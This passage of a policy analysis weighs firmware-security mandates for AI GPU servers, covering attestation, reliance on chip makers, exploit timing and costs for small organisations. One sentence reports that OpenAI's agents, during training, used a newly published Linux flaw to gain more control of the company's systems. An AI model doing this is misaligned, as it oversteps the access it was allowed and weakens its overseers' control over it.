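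How much this matters for a mandate depends on who is checking whom. A company that attests its own GPUs to detect remote intruders has little reason to worry about interposers. But a regulator that asks the same company for proof of compliance is relying on someone who has physical access to the machines and may have a reason to cheat. *Attestable Audit* (2026) advises against this arrangement and suggests that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the audit machines. For servers in the company's own building, a regulator would need tamper-evident seals or inspections as well as attestation reports.

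### A maker whose key or judgement fails

If an attacker stole the key NVIDIA uses to sign GPU firmware, the GPU would run the attacker's code. Attestation could still detect the code because its hash would match no published reference value. But attestation would fail if the attacker could also sign reference values, or if the altered firmware controlled the part of the GPU that produces the attestation report.

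Mistakes by the maker are harder for attestation to catch. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking the signature on microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore load malicious microcode that appeared genuine. Attestation also cannot settle suspicions about the maker's own code, like those raised about the H20.

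Independent review is the main way to address this gap. The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, runs the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme. A device maker hires an approved security company to examine its firmware, and the company publishes a short report that includes the fingerprint of the reviewed version. A customer can compare this fingerprint with the one in an attestation report to check whether the machine has the reviewed code. AMD cites this programme for its GPUs.

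The maker chooses and pays the reviewers, who can miss bugs. Each new firmware version also needs another review, which may be difficult for a server with 21 kinds of firmware. But this is the only response discussed here in which someone other than the maker examines the code, so a rule for the most important systems could reasonably require it.

Anyone can inspect the published designs and code of some roots of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed one of these, Caliptra, to be built into processors, GPUs and other chips. Google backs a similar project, OpenTitan. A buyer still can't easily confirm that the finished chip matches the published design, and an open root of trust may be checking closed firmware.

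### How much depends on a few companies

NVIDIA makes the GPU, installs its identity key, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. It presents its reference-value service as a single authoritative source, which is convenient for users but leaves them no independent source to check the values against.

Using another company's verifier does little to reduce dependence on NVIDIA. Intel's attestation service passes GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service for checking, and issues no result if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. In a 2025 test on Google's cloud, reported in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, the security company CENSUS found that the main attestation steps worked as expected. It also found that customers could not independently verify some of the firmware on which the process depended, and that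 the signing arrangements concentrated trust in the manufacturers.

MITRE's draft would at least make this dependence visible. It requires each piece of evidence to come with a statement of whether the customer is relying only on the chip maker's certificates, on a cloud provider's service, or on the chip maker's own service. Customers could then refuse evidence that passed through a service they didn't trust, but they would still have to trust the chip maker.

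A mandate would give GPU makers more power. If the law allowed only GPUs with a current attestation pass to run, an outage or a mistaken revocation at NVIDIA could stop work at many companies at once. Regulators could reduce this risk by letting operators keep signed copies of reference values and by allowing a grace period when a maker's service fails. But a longer grace period would give an attacker more time to use a firmware version the maker had just revoked.

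### Whether a pass gives false assurance

Attestation could leave an organisation less secure than having none if its staff trust it too much. NVIDIA advertises its attestation tools with the slogan "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure". A manager who believed this might cut spending on other protections, and an auditor might accept a pass as proof that the server is secure. However, the container flaw NVIDIAScape let a customer take over a server without changing any firmware, so a GPU on that server could have passed attestation throughout the attack.

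The objection is strong against a rule that treats a pass as proof of security, but much weaker against one that uses attestation only to check whether firmware has changed. When Eclypsium changed one bit of BMC firmware on a rented IBM server, the cloud's cleaning process missed it. A root of trust that measured the BMC from outside would have produced a different fingerprint, and comparing it with the reference value would have exposed the change. A signed declaration from the operator would not have exposed it, because the operator didn't know about the change.

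More detailed evidence can also discourage overconfidence. A regulator could ask for the components covered, their firmware versions, the time of the check, the minimum versions applied and the reason for any mismatch that the operator set aside, rather than accept "attestation passed". An auditor reading such a record for a GPU server would see if it left out the BMC.

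## The argument for requiring firmware security of everyone

Attestation gives a regulator a way to check firmware, but lawmakers still have to decide whose firmware the regulator should check. The case for a universal requirement combines arguments that economists, security companies and campaigners have mostly made separately. It has five premises:

1. Operators spend too little on firmware security because part of the harm from an attack falls on other people.
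2. Customers cannot see the state of a server's firmware, so they don't reward operators for protecting it.
3. Servers pass from one user to another, so a careless operator can endanger the next user.
4. AI shortens the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack, so operators who patch only when it suits them fall behind.
5. One simple rule is easier to enforce and harder to evade than a set of tiers, and a large common demand leads makers to build protection in by default.

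### Harm that falls on others

Suppose a firmware measure costs an operator $c$ a year and cuts the yearly probability of a damaging attack by $\Delta p$. An attack would cost the operator $L$ and everyone else $E$. An operator that considers only its own losses will pay for the measure if

$$\Delta p \times L > c$$

but society as a whole gains whenever

$$\Delta p \times (L + E) > c$$

In a hypothetical example, a firmware security measure costs an operator $50,000 a year and cuts the annual probability of an attack from 3% to 1%. An attack would cost the operator $1 million and other people $4 million. The operator declines the measure because it would save itself only an expected $20,000 a year, even though the expected savings for the operator and others combined would be $100,000.

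The harm to outsiders can be large because many AI operators hold other people's data and models. Between April and July 2026, analysts at the research company SemiAnalysis tested 32 GPU clusters from 25 cloud providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that weaknesses at some of these providers exposed information about banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. One provider's servers also hosted a company that sold the public access to AI models. An attacker there could have read the prompts of that company's users and perhaps changed the answers they received, although the users had no dealings with the provider. Most of the weaknesses were in network settings and outdated software, so the tests are better evidence of weak security in general than of weak firmware security.

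Price competition may make the problem worse. *Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2021) models firms whose customers differ in how much they know about security. A bigger firm is a more attractive target for hackers, so it gains less from cutting its prices to win customers. Better security makes price cuts more worthwhile and competition fiercer, which gives firms a reason to limit their security. In the model, firms that compete on price always provide too little security. GPU clouds compete on price, though the model isn't specifically about them or about firmware.

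Liability is an alternative to a mandate. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) argues that software makers have little reason to improve quality while their customers bear most of the harm, and proposes making them liable. Zero Day Clock's *Call to Action*, from a website that tracks how quickly attackers exploit new flaws, also puts liability for makers first among its ten demands. The same approach could apply to operators. If an operator expected to pay a share $s$ of the outside harm, it would adopt the measure when

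$$\Delta p \times (L + sE) > c$$

In the invented example, $s$ would have to exceed 37.5%. For firmware attacks it could easily be lower, because victims who can't detect altered firmware will struggle to prove where their losses began, and a small operator may go bankrupt before it pays them. This is a good reason not to rely on liability alone. But unlike a universal rule, liability puts the most pressure on the operators whose failures would do the most harm. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the think tank New America, also recommends that governments focus on giving data centre operators incentives.

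The inequality supports a mandate only when the cost lies between the operator's expected saving and society's. If $E$ is close to zero, the operator already has the right incentive. If the cost exceeds society's saving, a mandate would waste money. Protecting one cloud can also shift harm to others, since an attacker who finds it well defended may move to another. Society then gains less than the formula suggests, although a rule covering every likely target would leave the attacker fewer places to go.

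### What customers cannot see

Customers choosing between GPU clouds can compare prices and test speed, but firmware security is harder to judge. Some version numbers are visible from a rented server, which is how SemiAnalysis found outdated network card firmware at one low-rated provider. But customers can't tell from a version number whether someone has altered the code, or whether the provider rewrites it between customers. A provider that takes more care has higher costs but can't easily charge more, so it may cut back to match its competitors.

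The market has partly adapted. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* describes a public rating of GPU clouds that includes security among its ten criteria. Providers in the top tier can charge more, but SemiAnalysis attributes this to their lower overall cost to customers, so it is unclear how much of the premium pays for security. CoreWeave, one of the top-tier providers, advertises firmware attestation and isolated BMC networks in *Building for What's Next*, probably because some customers care about these features.

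Large customers can also write firmware protection into their contracts. NVIDIA (2026), which rents computing capacity from other companies' clouds, requires these providers to return all firmware to "a known good state" between tenants, put BMCs on a restricted network, and support TPMs on every platform. Providers must offer these features to all their customers or be on a clear path to doing so. A start-up renting eight GPUs from the same provider may therefore benefit from NVIDIA's bargaining power. These contracts don't help a start-up whose provider has no such customer.

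A disclosure rule could reach those other providers, for example by requiring each cloud provider to publish which components it attests, how quickly it installs updates and whether it rewrites firmware between tenants. Existing EU rules require makers to file reports with a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority*. These reports cover flaws in products, so customers can't use them to find out whether their cloud provider has installed the fix.

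Disclosure would cost operators less than a full set of compulsory measures, and it would directly address the lack of information. It would help less if customers didn't understand the disclosures or nobody checked their accuracy, so critical services may still need a minimum standard. But the argument applies only to operators that sell computing to others. A hospital running its own server may not know the state of its firmware either, but it has no computing customers who fail to reward good security. It needs better information and tools from the manufacturer.

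### Servers that pass from user to user

Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) describes rented servers as "second-, third-, or nth-hand hardware" that may have passed through dozens of users with full control of the machine. The same concern appears in the documentation for OpenStack, a widely used open-source cloud project with less to gain commercially. Its *Security Overview* lists changed BIOS settings and modified firmware among the things one tenant can leave for the next. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* extends the argument to AI clouds, which often rent a whole GPU server to one customer and later to another.

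Altered code can also remain on an AI server's network card. NVIDIA's BlueField cards contain a small computer with its own operating system, which a cloud may use to keep tenants' traffic apart. According to Nanos and colleagues, the default setting lets an administrator on the main server reach that computer and install new software on it. In a bare-metal cloud, the tenant is that administrator. Reinstalling the main server's software doesn't rewrite the card, so a change could survive into the next tenancy. Nanos and colleagues checked only a few providers and found at least one server with the connection open. They recommend that providers restrict this access and rewrite the card's software and firmware between tenants.

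People disagree about how serious the risk is. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that a changed BMC image survived IBM's cleaning process. IBM rated the problem as low severity, saying that the BMC's limited memory and processing power made such attacks difficult, according to SC Media. Eclypsium disputed the rating. The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware of any lurking spies* (2019) reports that IBM found no sign of malicious use. However, IBM's new cleaning process rewrote even BMCs that reported up-to-date firmware.

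Resale creates the same problem outside the cloud. A used server comes with its old firmware chips, so a university that buys one also gets whatever earlier owners left on them. A universal requirement would protect the university only if every earlier owner had complied. It would be simpler to require the seller to rewrite the firmware at the time of sale and have it checked independently, for example by attestation to the buyer.

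Such a duty would apply when hardware passes from one user to another. Cloud providers would have to meet it after every bare-metal tenancy, and other organisations when they sold a server. A company that buys new servers, uses them only for its own work and then destroys them puts no later user at risk. The risks of shared and second-hand hardware are therefore no reason to regulate the firmware on that company's servers for as long as it uses them.

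### Faster attacks after a flaw is public

If attackers exploit a flaw soon after its disclosure, an organisation that installs updates twice a year will be exposed for months. Guo and Tomlinson argue that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and makes attacks more cost-effective. Cheaper attacks could make small organisations worth attacking too, which is probably the best reason to include them in a rule.

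Their draft also says that the average time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen "by more than 1,000 since 2018", without giving a unit. The figure appears to be an error. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, which describes the dataset they cite, gives the 2018 average as 830 days, so it can't have fallen by 1,000 days. A thousandfold fall would have brought it below one day, but it hasn't fallen that far. The table gives the dataset's figures as of May 2026, grouped by the year in each flaw's identification number.

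| Year | Exploited flaws | Median delay (days) | Average delay (days) | Exploited by the day of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026, to May | 44 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% |

The averages leave out the most extreme 5% of values at each end, except in years with very few flaws. The dataset includes only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, about 1.5% of all those published. A median of zero therefore doesn't mean that attackers exploit a typical flaw on the day it becomes public.

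The table also overstates the fall. By May 2026, a flaw published in January 2025 had been public for about 16 months, so nobody could yet have recorded a delay of 771 days for it. If attackers first exploit it in 2027, the 2025 figures will rise. The early figures may be too high, because CISA's list of exploited flaws began only in November 2021 and attackers may have exploited some older flaws earlier than the record shows.

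Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, adds that a flaw's official publication date is often not the date it first became public. Jericho works on VulnDB, a competing commercial database, which lists 89 flaws exploited before disclosure in 2024, compared with 320 in Zero Day Clock. Jericho suspects that the trend comes mostly from skewed data.

A separate series from the security company Mandiant shows a smaller fall in the average time from a patch's release to the start of attacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus 7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a patch was available. Attackers have probably become much faster, though not by as much as Zero Day Clock's table suggests.

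It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. In Zero Day Clock's table, the median had already fallen from 771 to 68 days for flaws from 2021, before AI models were much use for writing exploits. AI does now speed up the work. Nanos and colleagues used AI models in their tests and built a working attack between two tenants of one cloud in an afternoon. They also report that OpenAI's agents, during training in July 2026, used a recently published Linux flaw to gain more control of the company's systems. Both examples involved software above the firmware.

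AI can help defenders as well. In a statement on Zero Day Clock, the security writer Bruce Schneier says defence is now improving too. Jericho replies that nothing in the data shows that defenders have the advantage. For firmware, the benefit to defenders may come slowly, because even a fix written with AI's help has to pass through each server maker, as with the EDK II flaw.

This complicates the argument that fast attacks justify a patching deadline. If attackers exploit a flaw before its disclosure, even an operator that installs the update on the first day may be too late, and no deadline can help until the maker has released a fix. Prompt patching still helps, because other attackers follow. Help Net Security describes flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited before the patches and three more exploited afterwards. Most of the GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis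 tested patch once a month or less often, so many of them could patch sooner.

Zero Day Clock's campaigners want security built into products, systems that owners can rebuild quickly, and rules that don't slow defenders with paperwork. They do not propose a patching deadline for operators. They also point out that hospitals and schools face some of the same attackers as the largest companies but have far less money. This supports protecting small organisations, but it could justify public funding or duties on product makers as easily as a duty on the organisations themselves.

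### One rule for everyone

If requirements vary by tier, operators have a reason to argue for a lower one. A company might describe its system as less critical than it is, or divide a cluster into parts that each fall below a threshold. With a single rule, regulators would not have to settle those disputes, and staff and suppliers would have only one set of requirements to learn.

CISA used similar reasoning for its Secure by Design pledge, a set of security goals for software companies. According to Security MEA's *Secure by Design* (2025), CISA and its partners made the pledge "all or nothing" so that companies could not choose which goals to pursue. That simplicity may have helped to attract signatories, whose number rose from 68 in May 2024 to more than 250 by the end of that year. However, the pledge isn't binding and doesn't cover hardware, and CISA could do little if a company ignored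 some of the goals, as ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* points out.

ITPro also mentions a binding example, a UK law against default passwords in smart devices. That rule suits almost every product, and makers can comply by changing how they set up each device. Requiring operators to replace the factory passwords on their BMCs would be similarly simple, but requiring attestation of every GPU would be harder because some GPUs don't support it.

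A single rule without tiers prevents disputes about how critical a system is, but companies can still dispute what the rule covers. A rule for everyone who runs "AI systems" has to define an AI system, and a company could claim that its GPU servers are mainly for graphics or scientific work. It could also satisfy a vague requirement in the cheapest way, as a designer could with ETSI's rule on secure boot.

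The argument about common demand is stronger. If every buyer needed servers with signed firmware and an independent root of trust, makers would have little reason to sell boards without them. Microsoft uses its position this way in a certification scheme that requires each device to be able to send evidence of its firmware and start-up to Microsoft's attestation service. Customers also tend to accept built-in protection. According to Zero Day Clock, when Google Cloud switched on security controls by default, 99.5% of customers left them on.

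In these examples, a platform owner or cloud provider makes the choice for its customers. They don't show that thousands of small operators would do the same work correctly if the law required it. Lawmakers who want better defaults can require them from manufacturers, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act largely does. This would also make up for buyers' weak leverage over AI hardware makers, which the Foundation for American Innovation noted. A small buyer would get safer equipment without negotiating for it or proving anything to a regulator.

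The largest weakness of a single rule is that it has to suit everyone. Mosayyebzadeh, Rudolph and colleagues (2019) built a bare-metal cloud system called Bolted that lets tenants choose their own balance of security, price and performance. Tenants with sensitive work can check the servers themselves instead of trusting the provider, while those who need less security have no extra overhead. Their prototype suggests that even one cloud can give the two groups different levels of protection. A single rule strict enough for sensitive work would impose unnecessary checks on other tenants, while a looser one would leave that work exposed.

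### Which premises support a universal rule

Only the argument from simplicity and common demand supports a rule for every operator, and it covers only inexpensive measures that suit almost any server. Replacing factory passwords and keeping BMCs off the public internet are good candidates. Demanding measures such as continuous attestation are poor candidates because their value varies too much between operators.

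Harm to others justifies stricter duties for operators whose failure would badly hurt outsiders. Customers' inability to see firmware justifies disclosure, and perhaps minimum standards, for companies that sell computing. The risk from earlier users justifies requiring everyone to rewrite and check firmware, but only when a server changes hands. Faster exploitation makes prompt updates more valuable for everyone. But it supports a deadline for operators only once a fix exists, and it is at least as good a reason to require makers to release fixes faster.

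Supporters of a universal rule could reply that these groups overlap so much that exemptions aren't worth the trouble. That may be true of large AI data centres, which often serve outside customers and hold valuable models. The argument is much less convincing for an organisation with a single private GPU server, no tenants and little data that could harm anyone else.

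## Cost and feasibility for smaller organisations

Firmware security would usually cost a small organisation much more per GPU than a large cloud company, because much of the work is the same for two servers as for a thousand. Small organisations also tend to have fewer specialists, older equipment and no spare servers. How much these problems matter depends on whether the organisation owns its hardware and whether it sells computing to others.

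### Four kinds of small organisation

| Organisation | Control over firmware | Main difficulty | Who else an attack could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up renting GPUs by the hour | Very little | Getting evidence from its provider | Its own users |
| Hospital or company with a few servers of its own | Updates and settings | Fixed costs, no firmware specialist, no spare server | People whose data it holds |
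| University cluster | Updates and settings | Servers of many ages, jobs that run for days or weeks | Its researchers and their partners |
| Small GPU cloud | Updates, settings and cleaning between tenants | Price competition, tenants it doesn't know | Its tenants and their customers |

Counting GPUs would not distinguish organisations that can update server firmware from those that cannot. A start-up that rents eight GPUs and a hospital that owns eight have similar computing power, but only the hospital can update its servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A GPU cloud provider with 20 employees is a small business by most definitions, yet an attack on it could expose the data of hundreds of customers.

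### What organisations have told governments

No published filing in the main consultations on AI security appears to cover the cost of GPU firmware protection for a small organisation. NIST does not seem to have released the comments on SP 800-234 or SP 800-239, although, according to Guo and Tomlinson's draft, comments on it are open to freedom of information requests.

Universities helped write SP 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). Its 17 listed authors include one each from the University of Arkansas, the University of Florida and the Ohio Supercomputer Center. Most of the others work for federal agencies or national laboratories, and none works for a hospital or a GPU cloud.

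NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session, summarises feedback from more than 1,400 comments on its draft Cyber AI Profile. The draft gave each security outcome one of three priority levels, which commenters found unclear. NIST would prefer to drop the levels, partly because priorities differ between sectors such as healthcare and retail. Dropping them is reasonable for a document with such a broad audience, but it would leave small organisations with less advice on what to do first.

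The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law summarises the comments that two of its industry groups sent to NIST. One group wanted organisations that use AI agents to be able to reduce their risks without becoming overburdened, but neither summary mentions firmware.

In a separate NIST consultation on AI agents, ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest data centres in mind could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 comments and found that only ACT's directly raised the effect of security standards on competition.

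Wallsten and Oh Lam don't see a major risk yet of one firm dictating the standard, because the market for AI agents has many layers. That argument applies less well to GPU firmware, which very few companies make. Wallsten and Oh Lam also expect NIST's voluntary standards to become hard to avoid, as courts use them to judge negligence and insurers make them a condition of coverage. A hospital could therefore face pressure to follow a firmware standard even if no law requires it.

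The UK's consultation on a voluntary AI security code drew 123 responses. According to the *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 62% of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs expected the code to affect them financially. The government asked for data, but very few supplied any. Some respondents mentioned a skills shortage, and some agreed that regulation would burden smaller companies. Others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory. The government replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security, and published a guide to help smaller organisations.

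Most members who contributed to the response from techUK (2024), a technology trade association, saw no need for a new national code. The objection most relevant to a firmware mandate came in another UK consultation, on how company leaders should govern cyber risk. Respondents feared that small and medium-sized firms would struggle with the costs, particularly if they had to pay for outside assurance. The government launched the governance code without an assurance scheme and aimed it mainly at medium and large businesses, as techUK's *Government responds to Call for Views on Cyber Governance* reports.

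### Fixed costs and the price per GPU

None of these responses gives a cost for firmware security, so an estimate has to start from assumptions. Suppose an organisation pays a fixed amount $F$ each year for specialist time, checking software and an audit, plus an amount $v$ for each server. With $n$ servers of eight GPUs each, its yearly cost per GPU is

$$\frac{F + vn}{8n}$$

If the fixed cost were $60,000 a year and each server added $200 (both invented values), an organisation with two servers would pay $60,400 a year, or $3,775 for each of its 16 GPUs. A cloud with 1,250 servers would pay $310,000, or $31 for each of its 10,000 GPUs. The small organisation would pay about 122 times as much per GPU.

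The result depends heavily on the fixed cost. The table keeps the $200 per server and varies the rest.

| Servers | GPUs | Fixed cost $5,000 | Fixed cost $60,000 | Fixed cost $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | $338 | $3,775 | $12,525 |
| 20 | 160 | $56 | $400 | $1,275 |
| 100 | 800 | $31 | $100 | $275 |
| 1,250 | 10,000 | $26 | $31 | $45 |

A GPU that rents for an assumed $2 an hour would earn $17,520 if it ran all year. With a fixed cost of $60,000, the two-server organisation would spend about 22% of its GPUs' potential rental income on firmware security. A small cloud with 100 servers would spend about 0.6%, so it could not easily argue that fixed costs make the rule unaffordable. If the fixed cost were $5,000, which might cover changes to BMC settings and a yearly check, the two-server organisation would spend about 2%.

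Small organisations could also share the fixed cost. If ten hospitals with two servers each split the cost of one $60,000 service, each would pay $400 per GPU, the same as a single operator with 20 servers.

The model is crude. A large cloud would have a higher fixed cost than a hospital because it has more types of server to test. The cost per GPU also doesn't show whether the protection is worth buying. If the $60,400 programme cut the yearly probability of a damaging attack by two percentage points, its benefit to society would exceed its cost only if such an attack would do more than $3.02 million of harm. That might be true for a hospital whose server held patients' records, but probably not for a university laboratory whose server held only public data.

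### Costs in the US defence contractor scheme

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Department of Defense's scheme for checking that contractors protect government information. Level 1 covers basic contract information, and Level 2 covers more sensitive material called controlled unclassified information. The scheme shows what can happen when a government requires small firms to prove their security, although it isn't about firmware.

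The public figures are estimates and survey answers, not measured costs. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) estimated that certification costs a small firm nearly $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it may assess itself, according to PilieroMazza's *SBA Commends DoW CMMC Suspension*. Assessments happen every three years, so the higher estimate is about $198,000 a year, close to the largest fixed cost in the table.

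A firmware rule should cost much less than this, because CMMC covers a firm's security far more broadly. The SBA's estimates may also be too high. It represents small businesses and had worked with them on their objections to the scheme. It expected more than 120,000 small contractors to need an assessment, so even its lower estimate implies a total of about $47 billion. Even so, the difference between its two estimates suggests that the outside assessment accounts for about a third of the cost, and that a firm allowed to assess itself would still pay the rest.

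The Department of Defense's cost figures for CMMC Level 2 cover preparing for the assessment, carrying it out, reporting the score and confirming compliance each year. They exclude the security measures themselves because earlier contract terms already required those, as Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) explains. No earlier rule has required most private operators to take specific firmware measures, so a fair estimate for a firmware mandate would have to include equipment and staff as well as the audit.

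In a 2025 survey by the software company Deltek, contractors named their three largest CMMC costs as new security tools, infrastructure upgrades, and writing policies and procedures. ExecutiveGov reports that 36% were hiring outside consultants. One contractor had already processed 50 documents for its certification. It had also paid a consultant to answer technical questions because CMMC assessors aren't allowed to give advice. A firmware rule could avoid this expense by letting inspectors explain how to fix the problems they find.

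The department paused the scheme before its second phase was due to take effect in November 2026. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the main reason was the perceived burden on small businesses. It adds that officials had intended Level 1 to be enough for most small firms. But large contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work didn't currently involve the sensitive material, partly because the contractors were unsure whether it later would. A firmware rule written only for large operators could spread in the same way if cautious customers demanded full compliance from every supplier.

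### Scarce skills

Even an organisation with enough money may struggle to find people who understand server firmware. According to CSIS, the US Government Accountability Office warned that the Pentagon had not shown that the workforce for CMMC, its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, could meet demand. James Kretchmar, a technology chief at the internet company Akamai, said of preventing outages that "you don't have infinite nerds", according to the San Antonio Observer.

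Some measures require much more skill than others. A general IT administrator can replace a factory password, switch off IPMI or put a BMC on an isolated network. Far fewer people can tell whether an attestation failed because of an attack or because of an error in the vendor's reference values. Lawmakers could require every owner to take the simple measures and require vendors to explain attestation failures, since vendors have the documentation.

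Small organisations can also buy help. The UK government found a significant number of companies already selling services that match parts of its AI security code, though this doesn't show that they know much about BMCs or GPU firmware. Outsourcing also adds a risk, because a service company with remote access to many clients' BMCs would be a valuable target for attackers. A university cluster is better placed than a hospital because it usually has its own administrators, who can work from SP 800-234 and share what they learn with other universities.

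### Failed updates and downtime

Any update may stop a server from working properly. On 17 November 2026, the US National Security Agency lost an internal network that its staff use for classified communication. The agency said this happened during "scheduled routine maintenance" (Toropin and Tucker, 2026, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*).

The Associated Press later reported a more specific cause in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to urgent patches for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. He said the patching had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. Several sources gave the same explanation in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked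 to software vulnerability*. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*.

The outage shows that hurried patching can disable an important system, even at an agency that describes its infrastructure as having "multiple layers of redundancy". PHP is ordinary web software, though, so the outage is not evidence about firmware updates in particular. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports that former security officials have also warned about the pressure to patch quickly. That pressure is likely to grow. Runtime's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* (2026) describes software patching as harder to manage every month.

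A failed firmware update can be harder to undo than a failed web patch. If the UEFI firmware or a logic chip stops working, the server may not start at all, and someone may have to visit it or replace a board. Suppose that 1% of firmware updates put a server out of action for five days, and that each server receives four updates a year:

- An organisation with two servers installs eight updates a year. It has about an 8% chance of at least one failure, which would halve its computing power for five days.
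- A cloud with 1,250 servers installs 5,000 updates and has about 50 failures a year. On average, fewer than one server is out of action at any moment.

The expected loss per server is the same for a small organisation and a cloud provider, but the cloud provider can cover it with spare machines. Relying on spares assumes that servers fail independently. A faulty firmware release could disable every server of the same model, so large operators normally try an update on a few machines first.

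A small organisation can do something similar by updating one server and running it for a week before updating the other. It could also let larger operators go first, if the legal deadline allows. But waiting doesn't catch every fault. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft traced its own outage of 11 November partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Each week of waiting also gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw that is already public.

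On a university cluster, the main burden may be interrupted work. Guo and Tomlinson note that one server's failure can halt a training run that takes several weeks. They recommend saving a job's progress regularly and using software that lets the remaining servers recover the lost work. A cluster with these features can take a few servers out of service at a time, but one without them may have to wait for its next maintenance day, which would make a deadline of a few days difficult to meet.

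These problems support flexible patching deadlines, but they don't justify leaving firmware unpatched. The time allowed could start when the manufacturer releases a fix for the operator's server model, and could be shorter for flaws that attackers already exploit. Operators that need longer could be allowed to isolate the affected component until they patch it.

### Older servers and closed firmware

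A rule that required a root of trust in every server would force some owners to replace working machines. If an eight-GPU server cost $240,000 and would normally last six years, retiring it two years early would waste $80,000. On these figures, which are also invented, early replacement could cost a hospital or university more than a year of the firmware programme in the earlier example.

Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the requirement only to new purchases. Older servers could stay in use if they were on an isolated management network and had no outside tenants. This would suit a hospital or a university cluster, but not a small cloud that rents whole servers to outside tenants.

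The exemption might also move old servers to the organisations least able to protect them. If large cloud providers sold their servers that lack roots of trust, universities and small firms would be likely buyers. Ending the exemption when a server is sold would prevent this, but would also deprive universities of cheap equipment. A compromise would allow the sale only after the seller had rewritten the firmware, and would keep the ban on outside tenants.

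Operators of every size, from a hospital to a cloud with 10,000 GPUs, normally can't read the code in closed firmware, so nearly all of them would be unable to follow a rule that made them guarantee its quality. Operators can fairly be held responsible for what they can see or change, such as the installed version, the settings and the response to a failed check.

When a firmware check fails, a large customer can press the maker for an explanation or require one in its contract, while a small customer may wait weeks for a reply. Requiring makers to answer every customer's questions about failed checks would help small operators more than imposing a duty on the operators themselves.

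### Moving the duty to makers and operators

The usual reply to these objections is that the requirements should fall on makers and operators, whose work would also protect their customers. Makers would sign firmware, release fixes and pay for independent review. Operators would install the fixes, isolate the BMCs and rewrite firmware between tenants. A company that rents GPUs would mainly have to choose a compliant provider.

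This works well for renters. If the cloud with 1,250 servers passed on its whole cost of $31 per GPU, a start-up renting eight GPUs all year would pay $248. At a cloud with 100 servers, it would pay $800. Both sums are small compared with the cost of running its own compliance programme for firmware it mostly can't access.

Commenters on the Cyber AI Profile also wanted NIST to recognise that developers, deployers and others have different responsibilities. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) on the profile's usability prefers an option with four roles: AI developers, AI deployers, AI governance and end users. A company that only owns and runs the servers doesn't fit any of them well. NIST assigns "the initial infrastructure of AI systems" to developers, but a start-up that develops a model on rented GPUs can't update the provider's BMCs. NIST also proposes a separate supply chain section that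 would include hosting hardware, but a firmware rule would need to go further and explicitly give server operators their own duties.

#### Organisations that own their servers

A hospital that runs its own servers is the operator, so it has no provider to update the BMC for it. The manufacturer can supply safe default settings and automatic updates, but hospital staff still have to connect the BMC to the right network and decide when the server can restart. A university's computing centre is in the same position, although the departments that use its cluster can inherit its controls. A small GPU cloud has to fulfil the operator's whole duty because its tenants depend on it.

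A manufacturer's duty to provide updates also ends eventually. If updates stopped after the Cyber Resilience Act's usual five-year minimum, a university that kept a server for eight years would get no fixes for the last three. It would then have to isolate the server, restrict its use or replace it.

#### GPU firmware that the tenant chooses

Organisations that rent servers can't rely on the provider for all their firmware security. On a rented whole server, or in a virtual machine with direct access to a GPU, the tenant usually installs NVIDIA's driver and so chooses the version of the GSP firmware that comes with it. A provider could keep all its own firmware up to date while tenants still run old GSP firmware on its GPUs.

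The remedy costs little, since the tenant only needs to install a current driver. But the provider couldn't fully comply with a contract or rule that made it responsible for "all firmware". It would be better to assign each type of firmware to whoever can update it.

#### Customers who don't check

Many small organisations already depend on suppliers for AI security. LGA's *AI*, a joint response from the Local Government Association and two partner bodies, says that local councils answered the UK consultation mainly as buyers because AI suppliers provide the tools they use. A security control that a customer inherits from its provider protects the customer only if the provider carries it out.

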